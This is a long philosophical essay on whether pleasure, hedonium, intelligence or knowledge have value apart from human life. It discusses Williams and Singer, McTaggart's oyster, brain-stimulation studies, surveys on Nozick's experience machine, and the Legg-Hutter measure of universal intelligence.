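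A maximiser can also accept the fixed reading and argue that we would value hedonium if we imagined it vividly enough, while a critic will predict that we would not. Moore and Sidgwick disagreed even about unseen beauty, so we can't safely assume that everyone would respond alike. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) describes this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. If half of humanity would value hedonium under ideal conditions and half would not, the definition gives either no answer or a different answer for each half.

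Suppose that a disease kills all the creatures in the hives. On the local reading, nothing on the planet has any value, because nobody there would value anything. On the fixed reading, the valley is as valuable as ever. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water, and a waterfall can similarly be disposed to delight people who will never see it. Elliott (2017), in *Reasons, Dispositions, and Value*, offers a related defence of the view that value derives from reasons. Critics of that view object that value could exist in a world without reasons. Elliott argues that the view can allow for such worlds if its defenders restate it in terms of dispositions.

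A more serious problem with the local reading is that it implies an engineer could make any planet excellent by stocking it with creatures who would, on full reflection, adore whatever was already there, even if it was only gravel. These creatures would be as easy to satisfy as Shulman and Bostrom's machine that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, but it is hard to believe that their arrival would make the gravel excellent. The local reading is much more plausible as an account of what is good *for* the creatures in the hives, because that surely depends partly on what they care about.

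The fixed reading is therefore the better account of what is good absolutely, but it gives human judgements less authority than it seems to. Lewis noticed that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. We would then have fixed the standard by those dispositions, and could have truly said that seasickness is a value. A philosopher in the hives could use the same definition and conclude that all the friendships on Earth are worthless. She would not be contradicting a human philosopher who called them precious, just as a person who says "I'm hungry" does not contradict someone else who says "I'm not". Some people fear that human values are fragile, and that a future built on slightly different ones would lose nearly everything of value. They may be right by the human standard, but that gives the inhabitants of such a future no reason to agree.

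### Williams and the well-meaning aliens

Bernard Williams thought that human beings need no higher authority than their own outlook. In *The Human Prejudice*, he rejects the idea that anything is important to the universe as a whole. He thinks that people who call humans insignificant specks still rely on this idea, because they assume a test of cosmic significance that does not exist. Human beings matter to human beings, and Williams thinks this is enough to explain why people give them special consideration. If he is right, neither the loss of humanity nor the creation of hedonium would matter to the universe.

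Peter Singer considers special consideration for human beings a prejudice, "speciesism", that resembles racism and sexism. Williams replies that it works differently. Racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about the intelligence of black people. But when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking about anyone's abilities, because "It's a human being" is reason enough for them. Singer would replace that reason with characteristics such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these should matter if being human does not. We care about them, but we also care about human beings. He thinks anyone who says instead that rationality is *simply better* is imagining that the universe itself values it.

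Utilitarians often appeal to an impartial observer who takes everyone's suffering equally into account. Williams thought that anyone who took on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both object that they count happiness as well as suffering. Grau defends Williams by suggesting that the observer would be in such torment that the world's pleasures would be little consolation. Grau may be right about an observer who felt everything. But a nurse can tell that one patient is in more pain than another without feeling either pain, and utilitarians need only comparisons of that kind.

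In his best-known argument, Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know much more than we do about running peaceful societies. They propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, because these cause instability. Perhaps they go further, and after studying human history thoroughly, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams doubts that people who have set aside all loyalty to their species could be sure they had a good reason to resist, since their reluctance might be just another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" Those who resist would be acting out of loyalty to humanity, much as a Basque separatist acts out of loyalty to the Basques. He thinks people already have this ethical idea but never need to spell it out, because no other species on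 Earth can argue with them.

In a 2009 reply that Grau quotes, Singer compares Williams's loyalty to the attitude "my tribe, right or wrong", where the tribe may be a country, a race or a religion, and says that he is on the side that does what is right. He gave the same answer in Conversations with Tyler (2023), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. When Cowen said he knew no utilitarian who would fight alongside the aliens, Singer replied that he would, provided the aliens were wiser than we are and gave full weight to human interests. He added that this is not like supporting a football team, because everything is at stake.

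The comparison with racism is stronger than Williams allows. Savulescu points out that racists could drop their rationalisations and say only "he's one of us", and their loyalty would then have the same structure as loyalty to humanity. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked. Grau is probably right about that, but the history of racism cannot show that species loyalty is justified. Williams also argues that racists treat people who can speak for themselves as if the only question were how to treat them, whereas with animals that really is the only question. But the aliens can speak for themselves too, so this distinction doesn't apply in the case where he wants loyalty to decide.

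It doesn't follow that all loyalty to humanity is a prejudice. Most people think a father may save his own child before a stranger's, and few would call him a bigot for it. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, thinks that Singer misunderstood Williams's essay. Shelly Kagan has argued that people can favour their own species without being prejudiced. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends Kagan's conclusion with a different argument, because many philosophers found his deeply unsatisfactory.

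But few people would let a father kill ten strangers to save his child, and Williams does not say where the corresponding limit lies for a species. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people on Earth are made of silicon. He expects that nobody would mind much, and concludes that species does not matter. Grau concludes, more plausibly, that people would still regard their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with genes. If so, loyalty to humanity might extend to descendants very different from us.

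Singer has to explain why the general good has a claim on someone who does not care about it. In another interview, Walker's *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, he treats this as part of a wider dispute, placing Williams with Hume and Mackie among the opponents of Derek Parfit, who believed that without objective moral truths nobody would have a reason to do anything. Singer's answer about the aliens also assumes that human and alien happiness can be compared. When Cowen asked what he would do if there were no common measure, Singer said he would not know.

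Even if Williams is right about loyalty, his argument does not show that a world without humans would be worth less. A mother can put her own daughter first without thinking that other children are worthless, and a human could fight the aliens while admitting that their cities were happier and more just than ours. Loyalty gives people a reason to resist replacement, but if humanity had died out peacefully a million years before the aliens arrived, there would be no one left to side with, and loyalty would be no reason to think less of their cities.

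## Pleasure apart from a life

Singer's answer about the aliens relies on comparing their happiness with ours. A plan to fill the universe with pleasure and nothing else also assumes that pleasure could exist without what normally comes with it. Whether that is possible depends on what pleasure is.

### What "pleasure alone" would mean

Chocolate, a finished crossword and the news that a friend's operation went well can all give pleasure. According to the felt-quality theory, they do so by causing one distinctive feeling, of the same general kind as a taste. Sidgwick looked for this feeling in himself but could find no quality shared by his coarser and more refined enjoyments. Roger Crisp, a present-day hedonist, has replied that enjoyment may be like colour. Red and blue things are both coloured although they share no shade, and experiences may likewise feel good in different ways.

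In *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, Nelson (2020) argues for a deliberately simple hedonism based on the felt-quality theory, which holds that all pleasures feel the same in some respect. In this version, the size of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration, and a person's welfare is the sum of her pleasures minus her pains. If this is right, the idea of pleasure existing on its own makes sense, because the feeling that comes with finishing a crossword could occur without the crossword, much as people with tinnitus hear ringing without a bell.

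Chris Heathwood's encyclopedia entry *Hedonism* objects that it seems odd to say a creature is enjoying itself if it has this special feeling but is not at all attracted to it. This suggests that pleasure depends on an attitude. C. D. Broad took "this experience is pleasant" to mean that I like the experience for its other qualities, such as its warmth or sweetness. Heathwood's own theory is roughly that a sensation is a pleasure if the person having it wants, for its own sake, to be having it at that moment.

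Fred Feldman thinks the basic kind of pleasure is being pleased about something, which doesn't have to involve any sensation. He imagines a philosopher, Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet for their own sake and gets them, without any sensory pleasure or pain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) presents Stoicus as a challenge to hedonism, since his life seems to go well without sensory pleasure. Feldman can answer that Stoicus enjoys the peace and quiet, and so has plenty of the kind of pleasure that matters.

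On these attitude theories, pleasure can't exist entirely on its own, because somebody has to be pleased with something. But that something can be very slight, so a mind that did nothing except enjoy a faint hum would still feel pleasure.

Both theories cause some trouble for someone trying to maximise pleasure. If pleasure is only a feeling, it is easy to separate from everything else, but a being could have it without caring about it, and it is hard to see how it would then benefit that being. If pleasure is an attitude, it always matters to someone, but the maximiser has to produce creatures with likes and dislikes in order to produce it.

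Aristotle's account gives the least support to separating pleasure from the rest of life. In the tenth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that pleasure completes an activity, as the bloom of youth completes people in their prime. Seeing, for example, is most pleasant when good eyes look at something worth seeing. Each activity has its own pleasure, which helps people do it better, while the pleasure of a different activity gets in the way. Aristotle observes that people who love the flute cannot follow an argument once they hear someone playing. On this view, the pleasure of geometry depends on doing geometry, much as the internal goods of chess depend on chess. But nothing in the account requires the activity to be human, and Aristotle thought that dogs and horses have pleasures of their own.

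Aristotle's theory that pleasure completes an activity fits the enjoyment of a crossword much better than that of a warm bath. A person lying in warm water does very little, and calling the feeling of warmth an activity uses the word very loosely. Even if he is right about the pleasures people care about most, there may be simpler ones that require only a feeling and someone who likes it. A maximiser who pursued only these would still need to show that having more and more of them would be worth as much as a human life.

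### An oyster that outlives Haydn

J. M. E. McTaggart, a British idealist philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought that pleasure would keep its value outside human life. Kraut (2017) explains in *Oysters and Experience Machines* that McTaggart compared a wonderful human life with an "oyster-like" one that has very little consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart concluded that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough. For example, if the human life contains 1,000 units of good a year for 90 years, its total is 90,000. An oyster that gets a hundredth of a unit a year would match that total after nine million years and exceed it after that.

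Crisp turned this into a choice for a soul waiting to be born. The soul can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write marvellous music, enjoy success and good company, and die at 77, or the life of an oyster whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. Most people still prefer Haydn's life.

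Kraut describes four ways to resist McTaggart's conclusion:

1. The oyster has no idea of itself as lasting through time, so it has a good now and another good later, but never more good over time.
2. After a while its pleasure reaches a limit and stops being good for it.
3. Each extra day adds something, but less and less, so the total never exceeds a certain amount.
4. Human goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any quantity of an oyster's pleasure.

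The first of these seems to prove too much. A newborn baby presumably has no idea of itself as lasting through time either, yet two days of colic are surely worse for it than one.

The second and third may work against McTaggart, but not against someone willing to make more oysters. Suppose an oyster's first year is worth a hundredth of a unit and every later year is worth one per cent less than the year before. The total for one oyster never reaches 1, even if it lives for ever. But ten million oysters that live one year each are worth 100,000 units together, which is more than the human life. If each further year of a life adds less value, a maximiser has a reason to keep lives short and create more of them.

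Kraut prefers the fourth. He compares the oyster to a student who writes many C papers and is still a worse student than one who writes a few A papers. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a student's standing depends on the typical quality of her work, while McTaggart's claim is about the total value of a life. But Kraut's case doesn't depend on the comparison. He thinks that people who know both mild sensual pleasure and the best of human experience can simply tell that no amount of the first is worth as much as enough of the second, and that this judgement needs no further explanation.

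A well-known argument challenges such judgements by comparing Haydn's life with one that is very slightly less rich but lasts a hundred times as long. Many people would prefer the longer life. The argument repeats the comparison, making each life slightly less rich and a hundred times longer than the one before, until it reaches an oyster's life. If every step is an improvement, the oyster's life is better than Haydn's. Kraut has to say that at some step a small loss of richness outweighs any gain in length. He might reasonably choose the step where memory or self-awareness disappears, though these could also fade gradually. McTaggart's supporters have to accept that the oyster's life is better. Both positions are hard to accept, and philosophers have not agreed on an alternative.

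### What a hedonist can say about the oyster

John Stuart Mill, answering critics who called hedonism a doctrine fit for swine, claimed that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so an intellectual pleasure could be worth more than a sensory pleasure of the same intensity and duration. Jeremy Bentham had appeared to deny this when he said that, prejudice apart, the game of push-pin is as valuable as music and poetry. Mill's test was to ask people who know both kinds of pleasure. If nearly all of them would refuse to give up one pleasure for any quantity of another, the first is of higher quality. This would explain why Haydn's life is better than an oyster's, however long the oyster lives.

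Moore objects that Mill has stopped being a hedonist, and *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism* (Berkovski 2012) develops this objection. If two experiences contain equal amounts of pleasure and one is better, something besides pleasure must make it better. Mill might reply that the superior pleasure is better *as pleasure*, just as scarlet is a better red than pink without containing anything but colour. Nelson could not say this, because in his theory a pleasure's size depends only on its intensity and duration.

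Even if Mill's reply works, it doesn't save the plan to produce pleasure on its own, because the most and best pleasure, in Mill's sense, would require minds able to follow *King Lear*. It is also unclear who could compare the oyster's pleasure with a human's. People who have been very drunk in a warm bath may have some idea of what the oyster feels, but they felt it with a human memory and a human capacity for boredom.

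A simple hedonist is more likely to say that the reaction to the oyster is mistaken because human beings cannot imagine large amounts. There is good evidence that people are bad at this. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A person who feels the same about 2,000 and 200,000 birds will probably feel the same about a thousand and a billion years of mild pleasure. She may also be imagining how bored she would get in the oyster's place, although an oyster does not get bored.

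As with the utility monster, the limits of imagination give people a reason to distrust their reaction, but not to believe the opposite. The hedonist relies on multiplication instead. This is fair with the birds, because the last one to drown suffers as much as the first. With the oyster, the critics accept the arithmetic but deny that such pleasures add up this way, and being better at imagining large numbers would not settle that. The sequence of gradually longer lives is a better argument for the hedonist, because each step compares two fairly similar lives.

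Kraut's own theory shows that someone can reject the oyster without thinking that pleasure needs a life in the real world. He is an "experientialist", meaning he thinks everything good for a person is an experience, but he counts pleasure as only one part of good experience. Most people looking forward to hearing an orchestra famous for its sound would be very disappointed to receive only the pleasure of the concert, without the sound. Kraut compares pleasure to the spices in a dinner, which are necessary but may not be enough to make it good. He thinks a rich experience could be just as valuable if a machine produced it, but he denies that the pleasure alone would keep most of that value.

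### Making hedonium

Hedonium is the extreme case of the oyster. It is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure per kilogram as possible, with everything that doesn't contribute left out. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes some ways a machine with this goal might save resources. It could simulate only the brain's reward circuits and omit memory, perception, language and decision-making. It could also compute a common step once and look up the answer afterwards, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

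Bostrom worried that one of these cuts might remove the consciousness along with the waste. The result would then contain no pleasure and be worth about as much as a smiley-face sticker copied across the galaxies. On the felt-quality theory, the engineer could make this mistake because nobody knows which physical processes produce the feeling. On an attitude theory, the engineer also has to keep enough of a mind for there to be someone who likes something, and a reward circuit with no memory or perception may not be enough. If Aristotle is right, the engineer has already removed the pleasure by removing the activity.

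Suppose the engineer succeeds and the hedonium really does feel wonderful. One argument that it would be good comes from Timothy Sprigge, who applied David Hume's principle that every idea comes from some experience. Sprigge (2000) suggests that people get their idea of what is good in itself from pleasure, and of what is bad in itself from pain. He says that when life is really joyous, everything seems good and stale questions about its point disappear.

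This argument has some force, since a person in severe pain does not need a theory to learn that it is bad, and intense pleasure seems good in the same direct way. But Sprigge's joyful person finds that *everything* seems good, including the morning, the company and the prospect of lunch. Hedonium experiences none of these, though its pleasure may still seem good to it, if something with so little mind can find anything good. Someone who thinks Sprigge's joy is valuable because it responds to a good world will place little value on hedonium, while Nelson would count only the feeling's intensity and duration.

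### Electrodes in the brain

Electrical stimulation of the brain seems to produce pleasure without its usual causes. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported putting electrodes in rats' brains and letting the rats press a lever to switch on a brief current. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours and nearly stopped when the current was off. In later experiments, some rats that could get food for only a short time each day spent that time pressing the stimulation lever and starved. Olds wrote of "pleasure centers", and the rats became a standard picture of a life of pure pleasure.

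Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, put electrodes in the brains of human patients, who could describe what they felt. In 1963 he reported on two men who wore boxes with buttons that stimulated different parts of their brains. One, who had narcolepsy, often pressed the button for the septal area. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He pressed it frantically to try to reach one but never did, which sometimes left him frustrated and nervous. The other man had epilepsy, and the button he pressed most made him irritable. He said it almost brought back a memory.

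Heath's most notorious patient was a 24-year-old known as B-19, whose brain he stimulated to try to make him heterosexual. B-19 pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. They described him as almost overwhelmed by euphoria. The published account contains much more about his urge to continue and his sexual arousal than about him saying the stimulation felt wonderful.

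In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. Stimulation also produced erotic sensations. She came to use it all day, often in short bursts at the highest setting, and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She tampered with the device to make it stronger, although the stimulation gave her episodes of rapid heartbeat. Sometimes she begged her family to keep the device away from her, but each time she soon demanded it back. Later she had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive.

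If this woman was in bliss, it was an alarming kind, but her behaviour directly shows only that she wanted more stimulation. There is now a good deal of evidence that wanting can occur without liking.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, measured liking separately from wanting. Rats, apes and human babies lick their lips or stick out their tongues at a sweet taste, and gape at a bitter one. Berridge took the reaction to sweetness as a sign of liking, and measured wanting by how much an animal would eat or how hard it would work. For a long time most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger that many drugs of abuse cause the brain to release, was the brain's pleasure signal. If so, rats without dopamine should not like sugar.

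Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats would not eat and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as ever when sugar reached their tongues. Mice bred to have extra dopamine ran faster for a sweet reward but did not show more signs of liking it. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein reported that electrical brain stimulation of the kind that rats will work for made them eat more, but the rats showed no more signs of enjoying the food and sometimes showed more signs of disgust.

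In 2020, Berridge's laboratory reported an experiment in which researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat approached a rod that gave electric shocks. Some of the rats became fascinated by the rod and kept going back to touch it, although it hurt them every time.

Liking seems to depend on much smaller areas. Berridge and colleagues found "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in one part of the rat brain, where opioid drugs double or triple the usual number of liking reactions to sweetness. Berridge describes pleasure as a gloss that the brain adds to a sensation. In rats, at least, the drug increases the pleasantness of the sugar. These experiments have therefore not produced pleasure without a sensation, though they don't show that it could never exist without one.

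The distinction between wanting and liking is widely accepted, especially in research on addiction, where people often report craving a drug they no longer enjoy. It is somewhat less clear in humans than in rats. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people a drug that increases dopamine, a drug that blocks it, and a placebo, in separate sessions. People enjoyed music more when their dopamine was increased and less when it was blocked. Dopamine may therefore contribute to some human pleasures, perhaps those in which anticipation is a large part of the enjoyment, as it often is in music. A rat's facial reactions also may not reflect what it feels, and Berridge acknowledges this by putting "liking" in quotation marks when he means a reaction that may not be conscious.

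All this makes the stimulation cases poor evidence about pure pleasure. The electrodes may have produced mainly wanting, so the starving rats that critics present as a picture of a hedonist's paradise may have been unable to stop doing something they hardly enjoyed. In the patients who did report pleasure, it was mixed with arousal, frustration or anxiety. These people were already ill, and they still had families, memories and plans that the stimulation could interfere with. A hedonist can agree that Portenoy's patient had a bad life, because it contained so much suffering. There were also very few such patients, and Heath's reports have no proper comparison with sham stimulation.

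The experiments are more useful as a warning to anyone who wants to build hedonium. An engineer who looked for the state that creatures work hardest to repeat might fill the universe with craving instead of pleasure. The experiments also bear on Heathwood's theory, which explains pleasure in terms of wanting. He could reply that a rat's pull towards a lever differs from the desire a person has during a massage for that very feeling to continue. This is plausible, but it means that lever-pressing is not a reliable sign of the desire his theory is about.

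### Nozick's machine

In a famous argument about pleasure, *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Scientists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and thought this showed that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. He thought they want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them.

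The person in Nozick's experience machine has experiences as rich as Haydn's, so the machine tests something different from hedonium. If her life is worse than a real life that feels the same, then even a full set of human experiences is worth less without the world they seem to be about. If it is no worse, Kraut's view can explain this as well as hedonism can, since neither holds that reality matters in itself.

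Berkovski sets out the argument against hedonism as follows. If only pleasure mattered to welfare, a life of perfect deception would be as good as an undeceived life with the same pleasures. But it is worse to have a secretly unfaithful wife than a faithful one, even if the husband never finds out and feels the same in both cases. So hedonism is false. A hedonist can reply that if a man with a small, symptomless tumour dies in a car accident, it is hard to believe that the tumour made his life go worse.

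Feldman has suggested a compromise in which pleasure counts for less if it is about something false. Suppose a husband's pleasure in his wife's fidelity has an intensity of 10. If she is faithful, it adds 10 to his welfare. If she is not, it adds only a fraction of that, such as 2. Berkovski argues, much as Moore did against Mill, that this gives up hedonism, because the wife's behaviour now affects the husband's welfare separately from the pleasure he feels.

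The compromise also wouldn't discount the pleasure of hedonium. Berkovski considers someone who is enjoying what he thinks is a cheesecake but is actually made of chicken. He is wrong about the cake, but he can't be wrong that he is enjoying *this taste*. Hedonium has no beliefs about cakes or wives. It only likes how it feels, so it isn't deceived about anything and its pleasure would count in full.

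### What people say about the machine

For decades philosophers treated the refusal to plug into the experience machine as a nearly conclusive objection to hedonism. In 1994 Adam Kolber pointed out that people already in the machine might refuse to leave. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He asked students to imagine a stranger telling them that there has been a mistake, that their whole life has been a computer program, and that they can go back to reality if they wish.

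Each version of the question went to about 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent wanted to return to their real life when they knew nothing about it. When that life was in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent wanted to return. When it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only half did. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the 13 per cent figure without mentioning the prison, which makes people seem much less interested in reality than they were.) De Brigard explains the results by **status quo bias**, a tendency to prefer a situation because it is the existing one.

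Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In 2012 he gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven versions of the story each. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's original (84 per cent) chose reality. The most neutral version was about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences there. He must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. About 55 per cent of the students who read this version thought the machine would be best for him.

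Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in Boris's story than in Nozick's. Weijers's talk slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), attribute about 16 of those points to rewriting the story to remove distractions, such as the fear that the machine might break. They attribute about 12 to asking about a stranger, and another 12 to saying that he had already spent half his life in the machine. Status quo bias may have contributed to the effect of the second change as well as the third, but it seems to explain at most 24 of the 40 points.

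In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with a less outlandish offer, a pill that would give people equally pleasant experiences. They found that 29 per cent of people accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. In an interview published by Societas, Hindriks said that 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their general functioning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who takes the experience pill still sees the world as it is and only feels happier about it. People who accept the pill but refuse the machine may therefore be consistent.

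### How familiarity changes the answers

Status quo bias can explain why someone refuses to plug into the machine even if she values its extra pleasure more than contact with reality, but it can't explain why she would refuse when familiarity counts equally on both sides, as in Boris's case. Suppose contact with reality is worth 4 to a woman, the machine's extra pleasure is worth 5, and the comfort of staying where she is feels like another 3. If she is outside the machine, staying out scores 4 + 3 = 7 against 5, so she refuses to plug in. If she is inside, staying in scores 5 + 3 = 8 against 4, so she refuses to leave. If familiarity counts equally on both sides, she picks the machine by 5 to 4.

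So she gives the answers that Nozick, De Brigard and Weijers each found common, while always valuing reality nearly as much as the extra pleasure. Status quo bias weakens Nozick's evidence that reality matters, without being evidence that it doesn't. Someone who gives reality no value but is more attached to the familiar could give the same answers.

We can tell these two people apart only if both options offer the same pleasure. Rowland (2017) gave 81 people recruited online such a choice in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. In the scenario, Boris has had half of his best experiences in the machine and half in reality, and he will be equally happy with either. Seventy-three people (90 per cent) said he should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant.

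The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a severe flaw that participants could not answer "it makes no difference", which is what a hedonist would want to say. Rowland had noticed the problem. Participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. If the others had been indifferent, about half of them should have picked the machine. This answers the objection well, although offering a third option would have been better.

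The survey cannot show how much reality matters, because someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure counts still has a small reason to choose the real life when it involves no loss of pleasure. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also suspect that people prefer real lives in such comparisons because real lives do more good for others, which is a separate question from what is good for Boris. Rowland told people to ignore the effects on everyone else, but people don't always manage to follow such instructions. In Weijers's study of Nozick's experience machine, about a third of those who chose reality rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would not work.

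It may also be wrong to call every preference for one's present life a bias. Basil Smith pointed out that De Brigard's students would have to leave everyone they knew. A woman who stays in a machine because the people she loves seem to be there is attached to more than routine. In 2018 Weijers put a version of Nozick's question to 140 Americans online, and 42 per cent accepted the machine. When 101 others read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68 per cent accepted. Much of what people want from reality therefore seems to be particular people. This does not help hedonism much, since the machine offered improved copies of those people in both versions, and most of the first group turned them down.

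Acceptance rose from 16 per cent in the classroom to 42 per cent online for what Weijers considered a cleaned-up form of the same question, so the answers depend heavily on the wording and on who responds. People who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, as were people interested in virtual reality, though Weijers warned that he had tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. The answers may change again if more people get used to virtual worlds. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to users who already find meaning in places like Second Life, an online world where people build homes and meet friends. He still attributes the refusals to bias and a dislike of risk.

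Philosophical training does not seem to help people much in judging the experience machine thought experiment. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr reports that philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story than other people were. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers misread or resisted the story, compared with 39 per cent of the others.

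Even a perfect survey would measure only what people prefer, and most people could prefer something that isn't good for them. The usual argument from preference to value is that many careful people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is worth caring about. This argument gets weaker each time somebody finds another explanation for the same survey answers. Rowland's result is the hardest to explain in another way, and it supports the modest claim that most people think pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well.

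None of these surveys covered hedonium. The students who chose the machine for Boris had read that he would still feel as if he were making his own decisions, striving for goals and sometimes grieving. They may well have chosen differently if it had offered him only pleasure.

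## Intelligence and knowledge as ends in themselves

Hedonium would feel pleasure without understanding anything. Someone who finds this empty might want to fill the universe with intelligence or knowledge instead. She would first have to define intelligence without describing a human life, because otherwise she could not tell how much of it a machine or a cloud of dust had.

### A score for every agent

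In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives signals and responds with actions, and an environment is whatever sends the signals. Some signals are rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

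In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and a player wins a dollar for each correct guess of how many will land heads. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, while always guessing none or always guessing two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change her guess.

Legg and Hutter combine an agent's performance in all environments into one number:

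Υ(π) = Σₘ 2^(−K(m)) × V(π, m)

- π is the agent.
- m is an environment, and Σₘ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program can describe and that never gives more than 1 unit of reward in total.
- V(π, m) is the total reward that the agent can expect in m, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(m) is the complexity of m, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
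- 2^(−K(m)) is the weight of m, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it plays one fairly complicated game superbly and can do nothing else.

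The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58. Legg and Hutter think preferring the simpler pattern is part of being intelligent, so a measure of intelligence should reward it on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor.

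Another of their games shows how much the intelligence of a choice depends on what an agent can reasonably expect. A stranger points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. The player doesn't know that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive, but yes was still the intelligent answer. This seems right, but only because such strangers are rare, and if they were common it would be more intelligent to be cautious.

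### How the ranking can reverse

The complexity of an environment, K, depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. This hardly matters for some purposes, but a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

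Suppose there are only two environments, each with two levers. In one, the agent gets its reward by sticking to the same lever, and in the other by alternating between them. An agent called Steady rarely changes levers and one called Rover often does. The shortest program for the sticking environment is 1 bit long on the first reference machine and 3 bits long on the second, and for the alternating environment it is the other way round. (Real programs would be much longer.)

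| Environment | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine | Steady's reward | Rover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticking | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Alternating | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On the first machine, Steady scores 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475 and Rover scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. On the second, Steady scores 0.1125 + 0.1 = 0.2125 and Rover scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. Steady is more intelligent by the first measure and Rover by the second, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

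Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such reversals can be extreme. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible intelligence score on the reference machine it is built for. An AIXI built for a badly chosen machine can score almost as low as possible on another. They also showed that an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score on a suitable machine.

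To get this second result, Leike and Hutter choose a machine that gives enormous weight to one unusual environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain rule, but gives no more reward once the agent breaks it. If the rule is to do nothing, doing nothing is nearly the best policy. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They regarded these machines as unnatural, and the results would be less damaging if there were a good reason to rule such machines out. But they knew of no satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural, and an earlier attempt to define naturalness mathematically had failed. Requiring every machine to be easy to translate into some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine still has to be chosen.

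No agent does best in every environment, so any ranking of agents depends on how much weight each environment gets. For any two agents that behave differently, there is a first situation in which they do. One possible environment gives full reward from then on for what the first agent does there and none for what the second does, and another does the reverse.

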